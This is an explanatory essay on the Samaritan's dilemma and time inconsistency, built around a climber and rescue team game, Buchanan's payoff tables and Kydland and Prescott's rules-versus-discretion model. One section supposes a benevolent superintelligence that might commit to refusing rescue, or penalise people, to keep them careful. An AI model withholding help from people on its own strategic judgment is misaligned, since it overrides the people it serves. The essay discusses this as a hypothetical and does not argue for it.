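# The Samaritan's dilemma and the problem of committing not to rescue

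## The problem of the helper who cannot refuse

A helper faces the Samaritan's dilemma when their readiness to help leads the recipient to make less effort or take more risk. The American economist James Buchanan named it in 1970, after the traveller in the New Testament parable who stops to help a wounded stranger. Economists have since looked for it in families, welfare programmes and foreign aid.

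Before starting up a wall, a climber has an hour's work to do, checking her rope and anchors and reading the forecast. She would rather be climbing, and she knows that the rescue team in the valley has always gone out for anyone in trouble, so she skips the work and sets off. Halfway up, an anchor fails, and she falls and breaks a leg. The team goes out for her in the dark, at some risk to its members.

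Before any accident, a climber decides whether to check her rope, based on a guess about what a rescue team would do. The team decides whether to go only after she is hurt on a ledge. Its decision can then affect whether she lives, but it is too late to affect whether she checks her rope. A team that cares about her will go, and she could predict that before she started climbing.

### The climber's game

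Suppose the bother of doing the check counts as a loss of 1 unit for the climber. Her chance of an accident is 1 in 100 if she does the check and 1 in 10 if she doesn't. In an accident, she loses 5 units if the team brings her down and 100 if it does not. The team loses 20 units in effort and danger on each rescue. This is the *cost of rescue*, which means everything that people other than the person rescued lose through a rescue. The average losses per climb are then as follows.

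| Climber | Team | Climber's loss | Team's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checks | rescues | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| checks | refuses | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| skips | rescues | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| skips | refuses | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |

The climber considers only her own loss. She loses less by skipping the check if she expects rescue (0.50 against 1.05), but far less by checking if she expects refusal (2 against 10). Skipping the check because she expects rescue is *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park in a less safe street. But an insurer can charge a premium for that risk, write conditions into the policy and refuse a claim with little distress. The rescue team has no contract with the climber, and it cares what happens to her.

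If the rescue team gives the climber's losses the same weight as its own, it minimizes their combined losses. Rescuing then gives the lower total whether she checked (1.25 against 2) or skipped the check (2.50 against 10). This makes rescuing a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the other party does. The climber has no dominant strategy, since her best choice depends on what she expects the team to do, but if the team always rescues, her best choice is to skip the check. Skipping and rescuing together form a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither party could do better by changing only its own.

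The equilibrium is stable without being good. Its total is 2.50, and the team would prefer either of the rows in which she checks, even the one in which it refuses. So a team whose refusal climbers believed would do better, by its own kindly standard, than a team that always goes out. (That ranking depends on rescue being expensive. At a cost of rescue below 15 it would turn round.)

A notice in the climbers' hut saying that the team no longer comes out would change neither the team's decision nor the climber's. Game theorists analyse games in which players take turns by reasoning backwards from the last move, which here is the team's. Going out means a total loss of 25, made up of the team's 20 and the climber's 5, while leaving her means a loss of 100, so the team goes. At the foot of the wall, the climber foresees this, compares only the two rows that include a rescue, and skips the check.

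Reasoning backwards also rules out equilibria that depend on a bluff. If the check prevented every accident, "she checks, the team refuses" would also be a Nash equilibrium. She would check because she feared being left, and the team would lose nothing by its policy because nobody who checked would ever fall. But the team would drop this policy the first time somebody skipped the check and fell.

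A threat is *credible* if others have reason to expect that whoever makes it will carry it out. It can work even if they aren't certain of this. On the numbers above, the climber would do the check if she saw even a 7 per cent chance of being left on the ledge. Where people can choose how much care to take, a rescue that is far from certain can still make them somewhat less careful. In a biography of Finn Kydland for Econlib, an economics reference site, David Henderson similarly argues that people estimate how likely a government is to give way on disaster relief, and that a substantial likelihood is enough to distort their decisions. But the rescue team prefers to go out after every accident, so the climber has no reason to believe there is even a 7 per cent chance that it won't.

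### Commitment and its price

A *commitment*, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it, could give her such a ground. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each must choose whether to swerve. One of them detaches the steering wheel and throws it out of the car where the other can see it, so the other has to swerve. Commitment can be a tool of coercion, as it is here, but the same work notes that the ability to commit oneself also favours the growth of cooperation. The rescue team could commit itself by selling its helicopter in the spring and making sure every climber hears of it.

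Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) distinguishes the cost of adopting a rule from the cost of keeping to it. Someone who adopts a rule gives up the freedom to respond to each case as it comes, and can weigh the expected loss against the benefits of stability. Keeping to the rule is a separate choice with its own cost. For the rescue team, adopting a rule of refusal looks worthwhile because it would cost 2.00 per climb instead of 2.50. But keeping to it means staying in the hut while someone is hurt on the wall, when going out would cost 25 and staying in costs 100.

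Some of the climbers who need rescue will have done the check. A *blanket refusal*, a policy of never helping whatever the recipient does, abandons them too. A *conditional refusal*, a policy of helping only those who took care or made an effort, would still help them, and if climbers believed it, it would give the best result in the table, 1.25. But it is no easier to believe than a blanket refusal, because the team still faces a choice between 25 and 100 when a climber who skipped the check lies on the ledge.

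### Where the idea comes from

Buchanan used the phrase in September 1970, in a paper on student protest that he gave in Munich to the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of mostly free-market thinkers. Equitable Growth's *Weekend Reading* reprints the paper with a hostile introduction. Buchanan asked why citizens who disliked what was happening at the universities kept paying for them. His answer was that affluence had placed modern man in "what I call the 'samaritan's dilemma'", in which modern man would not force people who refused to join the system to live outside it. Buchanan calls students parasites and animals in the paper, which explains the protests poorly.

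By then Buchanan had drafted a separate essay on the dilemma, in May 1970, within weeks of the National Guard's killing of four students at Kent State University in Ohio. He later cut the university examples. *The Samaritan's Dilemma* was published in 1975 in *Altruism, Morality, and Economic Theory*, edited by the economist Edmund Phelps, and *The Independent Review* reprinted it in October 2025. *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma* describes it as a pessimistic essay that reflects his gloom about Western societies, but also finds that it fits his general work on cooperation and free-riding. The argument can be considered separately from his mood when he wrote it.

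Buchanan's contribution was to describe the conflict inside the helper. The historian of economics Alain Marciano points out in ProMarket that Buchanan was concerned with the harm to the Samaritan. Economists often use his phrase instead for the harm that help does to recipients, who lose self-reliance and may end up poorer. The Samaritan gives money hoping that the recipient will work. If he takes it and does nothing, she is dissatisfied. If she withholds it, he may begin to work, but in the meantime she has to watch him go hungry. Buchanan held that people in this position compare the immediate pains and keep giving, because they lack what he called strategic courage, the willingness to bear a loss now for a better arrangement later.

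Marciano reads Buchanan's Samaritan as getting no satisfaction from giving or from seeing the recipient better off. If she did, she might be content to give and get nothing back, and the dilemma would vanish. This makes her charity odd, because the recipient's hunger pains her but she takes no pleasure in relieving it. The climbing case suggests that the dilemma can arise without such a strong assumption. The rescue team is glad to see the climber safe but still has reason to wish that she had checked her rope, because its members bear the burden of the rescue.

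A team that gave the climber's losses less than about a fifth of the weight of its own would leave her on the ledge. Knowing this beforehand, she would do the check. The helper's concern therefore undermines the threat not to rescue. A teacher handing back exams faces the same problem on a small scale, in an example of Buchanan's retold by FEE, a free-market foundation. Raising the grade of one student who complains is easy, but it leads more students to complain later.

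Two years after Buchanan's essay appeared, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified a related problem in macroeconomics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) compares *discretion*, in which a government chooses whatever is best at each moment, with a *rule*, a policy fixed in advance and followed even when departing from it would look better at the time. They found that discretion led to worse results even when the planner had an agreed objective, knew what its measures would do and when, and took full account of the future.

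People decide what to do today partly by what they think the government will do tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, a planner with discretion takes those decisions as given and ignores how expectations of its policy shaped them. The mathematics of optimal control, which engineers use to steer machines, leaves this influence out because machines do not act on expectations about future policy. People do, as when they build houses on a flood plain because they expect levees. Kydland and Prescott therefore describe planning as "a game against rational economic agents". The result is *time inconsistency*, which means that the plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

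Kydland and Prescott's result holds even with very little conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that it was more surprising to find the trouble in a society of identical households, since complaints about government are easy to understand under a greedy despot or where citizens' goals clash. The committee's background paper for the two men's Nobel Prize (2004) places their work in the context of demand at the time for a macroeconomics that gave people's perceptions of policy an integral role.

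Economists have not always seen the altruist's last move as a weakness. In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2007) notes that the economic theory of altruism gives two conflicting pieces of strategic advice. One is Buchanan's, and the other comes from Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem" of the 1970s. In Becker's setting, a selfish child acts in the whole family's interest if a generous parent shares out the money afterwards, because the child's share rises and falls with the family's total. The parent therefore benefits from acting last. The rescue team, however, has no payment it can reduce. On the night it can only go or stay, and staying would be far too harsh a penalty for a skipped check.

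### The same problem for a superintelligence

Suppose now that the rescuer is a *benevolent superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that is far more capable than people and cares how their lives go. This sets aside the usual worry that a powerful AI might want something other than people's good. Suppose also that the AI would foresee many dangers and could deal with many of them, and that people would know this. Its help might then extend beyond mountain accidents to illness, debt and war.

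People may stop looking after themselves if a helper would always save them. As with the climber, they may not believe the helper if it says it won't, because when they need rescue, the danger will be real, the helper will be able to save them, and it will be too late to undo their carelessness.

Greater intelligence and care would not obviously solve the problem for an AI. Kydland and Prescott argued that discretion can fail even when planners are not "stupid or evil" or short-sighted, so greater intelligence may not prevent that failure. Buchanan's Samaritan struggles to refuse help because she cares, and an AI that cared more would find refusing harder. But such an AI might rescue people so easily that their carelessness hardly mattered, or it might have ways of binding itself that no rescue team has. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* already identifies opportunities for cooperation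 in the particular ways AI assistants can make commitments.

Some modelling exists for much less capable AI. *Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023) places AI agents among people who play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other and both lose if both try. It compares a "Samaritan AI", which always cooperates, with a "Discriminatory AI", which rewards people who act well and penalises those who do not. The comparison resembles the choice between helping everyone and helping conditionally. But the model fixes each AI's behaviour in advance, so the people in it never have to consider whether the Discriminatory AI would carry out a penalty, as people dealing with a superintelligence that made its own decisions would.

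## Buchanan's game between helper and recipient

The climber's game used losses, which can be added and compared. Buchanan's game, from his 1975 essay, requires less information. A helper chooses whether to help, a recipient chooses whether to work, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The ranks show which outcomes a player prefers but not how strongly, so the helper's 3 can't be added to or compared with the recipient's 3. The ranks are still enough to work out what each player will do.

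Buchanan described two versions of the game. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* distinguishes them by who starts the interaction. In the active version, the helper has already made it known that she wants to help. In the passive version, the recipient prompts her to help.

### The active version

The helper's rank comes first in each cell.

| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
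|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper does not help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the recipient works, the helper gets 4 by helping and 2 by not helping. If he does not work, she gets 3 by helping and 1 by not helping. Helping is therefore her dominant strategy, as rescuing was the team's. The recipient would work if he expected no help (2 against 1), but he prefers not to work if he expects help (4 against 3). He can see that she will help, so he does not work. He gets 4, his best outcome, and she gets 3, her second best.

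Sescon works through both orders of moves and shows that the outcome of this game is the same. If the recipient chooses first, he knows that the helper will help whatever he does, so he stays idle. If the helper chooses first, he will stay idle if she helps, which gives her 3, and work if she refuses, which gives her 2, so she helps.

The helper would also turn down a chance to bind herself never to help. If the recipient believed the commitment, he would work, and they would end at 2, 2, which both like less than 3, 4. A mother who pays her student son's rent may be in this position. She wants him to study, but she would rather support a lazy son than leave a diligent one short of food.

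A conditional refusal does better. If she commits to helping only if he works, he chooses between 4, 3 and 1, 1. He prefers 3 to 1, so he works, and she gets her best outcome. She needs no commitment to help a recipient who works, because she already prefers to (4 against 2). The threat to refuse help is the difficult part, because if he stays idle to test her, she gets 1 by keeping her word and 3 by breaking it. She must also be able to tell whether he made an effort, which is easier with a job than with a job search.

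### The passive version

In the passive version, the recipient has the same preferences as before, and only the helper's change. She would rather he worked, whether or not she helps. If he works, she would rather keep her money, and if he does not, she would rather help than see him ruined. Her ranking of the four outcomes must therefore be, from best to worst, that he works and she does not help, he works and she helps, he does not work and she helps, and he does not work and she does not help.

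| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Helper does not help** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither player now has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria. In one, he works and she does not help (4, 2). In the other, he is idle and she helps (2, 4). Each equilibrium is one player's favourite outcome and only the other's third choice. Sescon compares this to the game of hawk and dove, in which each rival wants to fight if the other will back down, and both do worst if they both fight.

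Whoever moves first gets their favourite outcome. If the recipient makes it clear that he won't work, the helper gets 2 for helping and 1 for refusing, so she helps. If she has already made it impossible for herself to help, he gets 2 for working and 1 for being idle, so he works. A blanket refusal therefore gets her the best outcome in the table, and she won't regret it, because she doesn't want to help him once he is working.

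Conditional refusal, which worked so well for the Samaritan in the active version, is a weaker policy here than blanket refusal. It gives each player a payoff of 3 and requires two commitments. She has to threaten to refuse an idle recipient, whom she would rather help, and promise to help a working one, whom she would rather not help. The recipient prefers the conditional policy to the blanket one.

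Rescue from avoidable danger resembles the passive version because a rescue team would rather not be needed. How close the resemblance is depends on how often careful people get into trouble. The figures below add to the climber's game a loss of 0.3 per climb for keeping a team on call, so "rescue" now means having a team and "refuse" means having none. They show the combined losses of climber and team at three accident rates among climbers who check.

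| | No accidents after a check | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks, rescue** | 1.30 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| **Checks, refuse** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| **Skips, rescue** | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| **Skips, refuse** | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

If checking prevents every accident, a team is needed only when some climbers don't check, and its order of preference is exactly that of the passive helper. At a rate of 1 in 50, its order is that of the active helper, and a blanket refusal would leave things worse (3.00) than rescuing the careless (2.80). A rate of 1 in 100 is an intermediate case, in which the team would still rather rescue everyone who falls but would gain from a blanket refusal if climbers believed it.

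The case for never helping depends on how much of the danger people can avoid by taking care. It is strong when a simple precaution removes the hazard. Hazards such as serious illness strike many careful people, so the active version of the dilemma fits them better, and a policy of never helping would be a mistake even if everyone believed it.

The passive version also explains why the helper often ends up in the equilibrium she dislikes. Unless the helper has committed herself beforehand, the recipient moves first, as the climber does with her rope.

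### Strategic courage

Helpers and recipients often meet many times. Suppose they play the active game repeatedly and the payoff ranks are amounts. The helper helps as long as the recipient works, but refuses help for two rounds after any round in which the recipient is idle. The recipient gains 1 by being idle once (4 instead of 3), but then loses 2 by working through two rounds without help, so the policy deters him if he believes it.

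If he does not believe it, she has to show him. She gets 2 in each round of refusal and 4 in every round after that, whereas giving in would get her 3 every time. She draws level after four rounds and is ahead from the fifth. But if he holds out by staying idle, she gets only 1 a round for as long as the contest lasts. Koboldt, in *Rational Samaritans, strategic moves, and rule-governed behavior*, models such strategies as finite automata, simple machines that change state according to what the other player has done.

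A helper needs strategic courage to bear those early losses. Marciano, in ProMarket, identifies two ways she could develop it. She can compare the pain of refusing now with the benefit of a recipient who works later. Or she can follow what Buchanan called an "ethic of personal responsibility" and help only people willing to make an effort, even when refusing someone is painful, because she thinks that is the responsible way to behave.

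The ethic has an advantage over the calculation because it spares the helper from deciding again each time she faces a hungry person, when the pain of refusing is certain and the later benefit is a guess. It can guide her even if nobody else knows she holds it, and if others do know, her threat becomes credible. But the ethic only helps if it is stronger than her pity, and Buchanan thought that in most people, whom he called "soft", it no longer was.

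Buchanan wrote of modern people that "we may be simply too compassionate for our well-being", in a passage that Sescon quotes, and he thought the same excess endangered social order and production. Rising affluence was one explanation among several. He hypothesized that modern people could no longer make the choices needed to keep others from preying on them, and that the predators might not know they were doing it. That last point is more defensible, because the recipient in the game needs no bad intentions and only has to do what suits him, given the help he expects.

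The rest of Buchanan's argument goes well beyond what the game can support. The tables show what happens if a helper has a certain ranking, but not how many people have that ranking or whether it is more common now than a century ago. For that, Buchanan would have needed evidence on how helpers behaved in different periods. One could also accept every step of the game and still conclude that the helper is right to give, if idleness does little harm and the recipient would starve without help.

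Buchanan saw the same structure in situations that don't involve compassion. Marciano's essay in ProMarket gives the example of an owner whose rights somebody violates. If enforcing the rights costs more than the loss, the owner puts up with the theft and the thief has nothing to fear. Likewise, people who pay for a public good may let free-riders enjoy it because keeping them out would cost more than it saved. Compassion is therefore only one of several reasons why someone may be better off, at the time, not carrying out a threat.

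Institutions may make up for people's lack of courage. Buchanan suggested small groups whose members could influence one another, and constitutional rules adopted by everyone. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025), published with the reprint of Buchanan's essay, also discusses his idea of institutions that spare people personal involvement in welfare. For example, an official can apply a rule to a file without having to watch anyone go hungry.

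Schmidtchen (2002), in *To Help or Not to Help*, treats the dilemma as fundamentally a problem of time inconsistency and compares three possible solutions. The helper can punish idleness in a repeated game, change the game so that the players move in turn, or delegate the decision to an agent. Schmidtchen concludes that only delegation works. Skarbek (2016), in *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, is more hopeful about rules that private charities adopt for themselves.

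The active table supports Schmidtchen's claim about the order of moves, since the helper gained nothing by going first. Schmidtchen's claim about punishment is harder to accept in full. If both players know which round is the last, the helper will help in that round whatever has happened before. Refusing in the round before it therefore achieves nothing, and the same reasoning rules out the threat in every earlier round. Without a known last round, the policy of two refusals can hold, provided she cares enough about the future. But permanent exploitation is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and nothing in the game determines which of the two the players will settle into. A climber left on a ledge may also have no later round in which to do better, in which case any lesson would be for other climbers.

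### Whether altruism causes the dilemma

Buchanan did not say why his helper helps, and later economists have mostly assumed that she is an altruist. Dughera and Marciano (2022), in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, make this assumption explicit in Buchanan's model and find that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma.

The top row of the active table suggests why. If the help costs the same whether or not the recipient works, a helper who cared only about her own money and his happiness would want him to be idle, because he is happier that way (4 against 3). But Buchanan's helper wants him to work. To get that preference, Dughera and Marciano have to add to the model the displeasure she feels at helping someone who does not reciprocate.

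A rescue team does not need this extra ingredient, because the burden of going out is enough to make it wish the climber had checked her rope. The case for the dilemma is therefore stronger when rescue is burdensome than it is in Buchanan's essay.

Dughera and Marciano also find that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show strategic courage. The climber's game, with its original numbers, illustrates how strong this effect can be. Suppose the team gives the climber's losses some weight relative to its own, and that leaving one careless climber on the ledge convinces all later climbers that the team rescues only those who checked. This refusal adds to the team's weighted loss that night and reduces it on every later climb.

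| Weight on climber's losses | Added loss from one refusal | Gain per later climb | Climbs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 1.53 | 18 |
| 1 | 75 | 1.25 | 60 |
| 2 | 170 | 0.70 | 243 |

Courage is harder for a team that cares more about climbers. The refusal hurts that team more, and the team gains less from it because it also minds more about the hour's bother it imposes on them. A team with a weight of 2 needs more than thirteen times as many later climbs to make up for the refusal as a team with a weight of one half. This assumes that one refusal would convince everybody, which is generous, so in practice both teams would need even more climbs.

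The same paper finds that the dilemma is an evolutionarily stable outcome, which means that once a population settles into it, a few people who behave differently will do worse than the rest and their behaviour will not spread. In the active table, where helpers help and recipients are idle, a lone helper who refuses gets 1 instead of 3, and a lone recipient who works gets 3 instead of 4. Recipients form their expectations from helpers in general, so one brave helper bears the whole loss from refusing but barely changes those expectations. There is therefore little reason to expect courage to build up by itself.

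### Whether the outcome is a bad one

Marciano (2022), in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, goes further and argues that the situation may not be a dilemma. Once the helper's altruism passes a certain threshold, the game reaches the outcome Buchanan predicted, in which the helper gives help and the recipient does not work. But that outcome is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. Both players are satisfied with it and each needs the other, which explains the paper's title.

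Buchanan's own ranks show this, since going from 3, 4 to 4, 3 helps the helper and hurts the recipient. In the passive table, every outcome except 1, 1 is efficient in this sense. The climber's game also involves a tradeoff. If she starts checking, the team's average loss falls by 1.80, but hers rises by 0.55.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, though. It rules out waste that nobody wants, but it allows a large loss to one side for a small gain to the other. If the team could see that the climber had done the check, it could pay her 1 unit to do it and both would be better off. The helper also still has a complaint, because her readiness to help leads the recipient to make less effort, and she prefers the outcome his effort would bring about. If she is so altruistic that she no longer prefers that outcome, the dilemma disappears.

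According to Marciano, the result holds only if the players take as given the rules of the game and the ethical rules they live by. They could avoid this equilibrium if they adopted what he calls a constitutional perspective and chose the rules themselves. An idle recipient has no obvious reason to agree to new rules that leave him with an outcome he ranks one place lower. But people who did not yet know whether they would be climbers or rescuers would have a reason to agree, because the total loss is 1.25 under a conditional refusal that works and 2.50 without it.

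In a common form of the dilemma, the recipient saves too little, knowing that an altruist will make up for any shortage later. Lagerlöf (1999) shows that this result depends on both sides being fully informed. With only slight uncertainty, saving becomes a signal from which the helper draws conclusions about the recipient. The game can then have an equilibrium arbitrarily close to an efficient outcome, and there can even be equilibria in which the recipient saves too much.

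This makes the standard result look more fragile than it does in Buchanan's tables. However, Lagerlöf shows only that the good outcome can occur, not that it will. Signals are also of little use in an emergency, because the team can already see that a climber with a broken leg needs help.

### Help that encourages effort

In both of Buchanan's tables, the recipient works less if he expects help. Sescon argues that this depends on the kind of help. Help is a *substitute* for effort if it leads the recipient to reduce his effort, and a *complement* if it leads him to maintain or increase it.

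Sescon's example is a farming family that works four hours a day on a small plot and does not grow quite enough to eat. If a donor gives just enough food to fill the gap, the family goes on working four hours. If the donor gives more, the family may cut its work to two. If the family also has several hectares that it lacks the means to farm, a small tractor and some training would let it run a commercial farm, and its best working day might rise to eight hours. A family with no spare land may instead rent the tractor out and work less.

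Sescon pairs three kinds of helper with four kinds of recipient to see how general the dilemma is. The helper may help everyone, only those who work, or only those who do not. The recipient may work always, never, only if helped, or only if not helped. Two of the twelve pairings produce the dilemma, and these are Buchanan's active and passive versions. Both involve the recipient who works only if not helped. A recipient who would never work is not exploiting anybody, because help does not change what he does.

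In another pairing, the helper helps only those who work and the recipient works only if helped. Both could do well together, but each may hold back for fear that the other will, a problem of trust that the helper can solve by giving first. In a third pairing, the helper again prefers to refuse the idle, but the recipient works only if not helped. If they choose simultaneously, no fixed pair of actions is stable, because he would be idle if she helped, she would then stop helping, he would then work, and she would then help again. But if he has to choose first, he works because he knows she will help him only if he does. This helper gets the benefit of a conditional refusal without any commitment, because she would rather refuse an idle recipient than help him.

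The dilemma arises in only two of the twelve pairings, but it may still be common, since some pairings are surely far more common than others. The result is also somewhat circular. Sescon defines a substitute as help that reduces effort, and the dilemma is a situation in which help reduces effort, so it could hardly arise with any other kind of help. The definitions are still useful in practice, because a helper often has some choice about what to give and can look for help that is worth more to people who make an effort.

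Rescue can encourage some kinds of care while replacing others. If a team can find only climbers who carry a radio, the prospect of rescue gives them a good reason to carry one but weakens their reason to check the rope. A team that trains climbers, or sends them forecasts they can use only if they plan their routes, encourages more kinds of care, but when it brings down someone with a broken leg, it replaces the care she did not take.

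The amount of help matters too. Sescon finds that a helper who moves first can choose an amount that does not reduce the recipient's effort, such as food that just fills the gap. This assumes that the helper keeps to that amount, and Sescon cites a review of models of foreign aid that gives reason to doubt that she will. For example, a donor announces enough food to cover a family's shortfall, but the family expects more and works less, so the shortfall has grown by the time the food is due. Both the family and the donor would now be better off if the donor gave more than the announced amount, so the donor does. Giving a tractor to a family with land to spare avoids this problem, because the family would not gain from working less even if it expected the donor to give in.

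## Why the best plan is abandoned when its moment comes

A donor who announces just enough food to cover a family's shortfall, and later gives more, wants the same thing throughout. Kydland and Prescott identified what a planner in this position leaves out. In a footnote to their 1977 paper, they recall that they originally wanted to show that optimal control could be applied to an economy whose members look ahead. They at first considered the method's failure to reach the best result a minor problem, but changed their minds largely because of criticism from the economist Christopher Sims.

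### The two-period problem

In each of two periods, the planner sets a policy (π₁, then π₂) and people make a decision (x₁, then x₂). On a flood plain, x₁ might be the number of houses people build and π₂ the amount of flood protection the government provides later. The function S gives the value of the whole outcome to society, by a standard that everyone accepts:

S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂)

People's decisions depend on policy and on what they have already done:

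x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

Although π₂ comes after x₁, it appears in the equation for x₁ because people foresee it.

Suppose the second period has arrived. The houses are standing, and no policy can change x₁. The planner chooses the π₂ that makes S as large as possible, which is the point where a small further change would make no difference:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ = 0

The expression ∂S/∂π₂ is the rate at which S changes with π₂, with all else fixed. The rest is the effect of π₂ on people's behavior in the second period, multiplied by the value of that behavior to society. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if the planner does what is best in every period, given past decisions and the expectation that later policies will be chosen in the same way.

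Now suppose that the planner could fix π₂ at the start and that everyone believed it. A small change in π₂ would then change x₁ as well, so the condition for the best plan has an extra term:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier private choice, ∂X₁/∂π₂, multiplied by the value to society of a change in that choice, including its effect through x₂. More flood protection leads people to build more houses on the plain, and each house makes society worse off, so the term is negative. The best plan therefore includes less protection than the government will want to provide once the houses exist.

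A planner with discretion reaches the best plan only if the extra term is zero. The term is zero only if people's early decisions do not respond to the later policy, or if a small change in those decisions does not affect S.

The planner is arguably right to ignore the extra term in the second period, since nothing can then affect x₁. Kydland and Prescott agree that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently". They attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that would make later policymakers consider how expectations of their policy affected earlier decisions.

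The result also doesn't depend on anyone's preferences changing. Economists already knew that a plan could be abandoned if each generation wanted something different from the one before, but in Kydland and Prescott's problem, S is the same function in both periods.

Their term "consistent" can mislead because it describes the worse policy. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, instead use "time-consistent" for the policy that achieves the long-run goal.

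### Flood plains, patents and prices

Kydland and Prescott assume that society would be better off with no houses on a certain flood plain, but that if houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people knew that the government would never build them, they would live elsewhere. But each person knows that if he and others build on the plain, the government will protect them. So unless a law forbids it, they build houses there, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams and levees.

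Buol and Vaughan's version of the story has disaster relief instead of levees. The government announces that flood victims will get no help, people ignore the announcement, the river floods, and after a public outcry the government compensates everyone in full. This result is worse than with levees because the homes are destroyed and taxpayers still pay for them. But Buol and Vaughan also see a disadvantage in a strict rule against relief. If a river that seldom floods sweeps away homes, people who had little reason to expect it get no help under the rule, just as the climber who checked her rope gets none under a blanket refusal.

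Patents pose the same problem, except that the later temptation is to give too little. Once an invention exists, society does best if anyone may copy it, because a patent lets the inventor charge a monopoly price. A planner choosing afresh each day would therefore refuse to protect anything already invented, and people would have less reason to invent anything new. Kydland and Prescott remark that few would take this policy seriously. Economists ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the loss to buyers. The extra term is positive here because protection encourages invention, which society wants more of.

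Investors face a similar danger. When Kydland and Prescott were writing, some people proposed taxing away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. They argued, correctly, that a tax could not affect past decisions, but companies that expect such taxes look for less oil. Kydland and Prescott also suggest that a majority of workers might sensibly choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth. Savers who felt safe would save more, and the extra capital would raise wages.

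In their model of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if prices rise faster than people expected. Once people have formed their expectations, a central bank that wants less unemployment gains from a little surprise inflation. People foresee this, so inflation ends up too high and unemployment is no lower than it would be with stable prices. In a comment printed with the article by Stokey, Peter Ireland gives a simple version. The excess inflation equals *b* times *α*, where *α* is how far below the natural rate the bank wants unemployment to be and *b* is how much it cares about this, so there is no excess if either is zero. In another comment on the same article, Lars Svensson judged that by 2002 the average excess seemed to have gone, probably because central banks had stopped aiming for more output than the economy could sustain. A rescuer would find it harder to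 remove the temptation this way, because they would have to stop caring whether people die.

### A planner without the usual faults

Economists had argued for rules before 1977. Milton Friedman did so in 1948 on the grounds that governments don't know how large the effects of their measures will be or when they will come, so they may do harm by trying to steer the economy. Kydland and Prescott's planner knows both the size and the timing of these effects.

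Kydland and Prescott's planner abandons the best plan despite looking far ahead. The planner leaves out only the effect that today's policy had on people's earlier decisions, through what they expected. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a 2018 primer, instead describes a policymaker "with a short horizon" who is tempted by a temporary boom, and recommends long terms of office for central bankers. A long horizon can help if people judge a policymaker by past conduct, since the policymaker then has a reputation to protect.

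Ill will isn't the cause either, though real governments may be ignorant, hasty or corrupt. Stokey suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests rather than time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott tested whether learning from experience could solve this problem, using a simulated economy in which the government varies an investment tax credit to keep output steady. Economists estimate how firms respond to the credit and calculate the best policy, assuming that firms will keep responding in the same way. Once the government adopts the policy, firms adjust to it. The economists' estimates then no longer fit, so they calculate a new policy.

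This process usually settled on the consistent policy. In every such case, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one run, the first two rounds of revision improved results, but after the third they got worse, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and the swings in the economy grew with each round. These runs show that a planner can revise its policy in response to good evidence and end up further from the best plan. They don't show how often real policy goes wrong in this way, because they used invented preferences and a simplified industry.

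### A rescue example

The climber's game had a single climber, whose check was worth doing whether or not anyone would rescue her. But people differ, and some risks are worth taking even when all the costs are counted. The following example, with invented figures, shows how this affects the case for refusing rescue.

A person can be reckless, which gives her a benefit *b* and a 1 per cent chance of an accident. An accident does her 1,000 units of harm if nobody rescues her and 100 if somebody does, but a rescue imposes a loss of 300 on others. Her average loss from recklessness is therefore 10 without rescue and 1 with it. She will be reckless if *b* is above 10 when she expects no rescue, or above 1 when she expects one. If accidents lead to rescue, others lose 3 on average, which brings the total average loss to 4. Her risk is then worth taking, from society's point of view, only if *b*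 is above 4.

Suppose three people have benefits of 2, 6 and 12. The table gives total welfare, the sum of the benefits minus all the average losses, for the cost of 300 and a higher cost of 800.

| Policy | Total at a cost of 300 | Total at a cost of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue everyone | 8 | -7 |
| Rescue nobody | 2 | 2 |
| Rescue everyone, and those rescued pay the cost | 10 | 3 |

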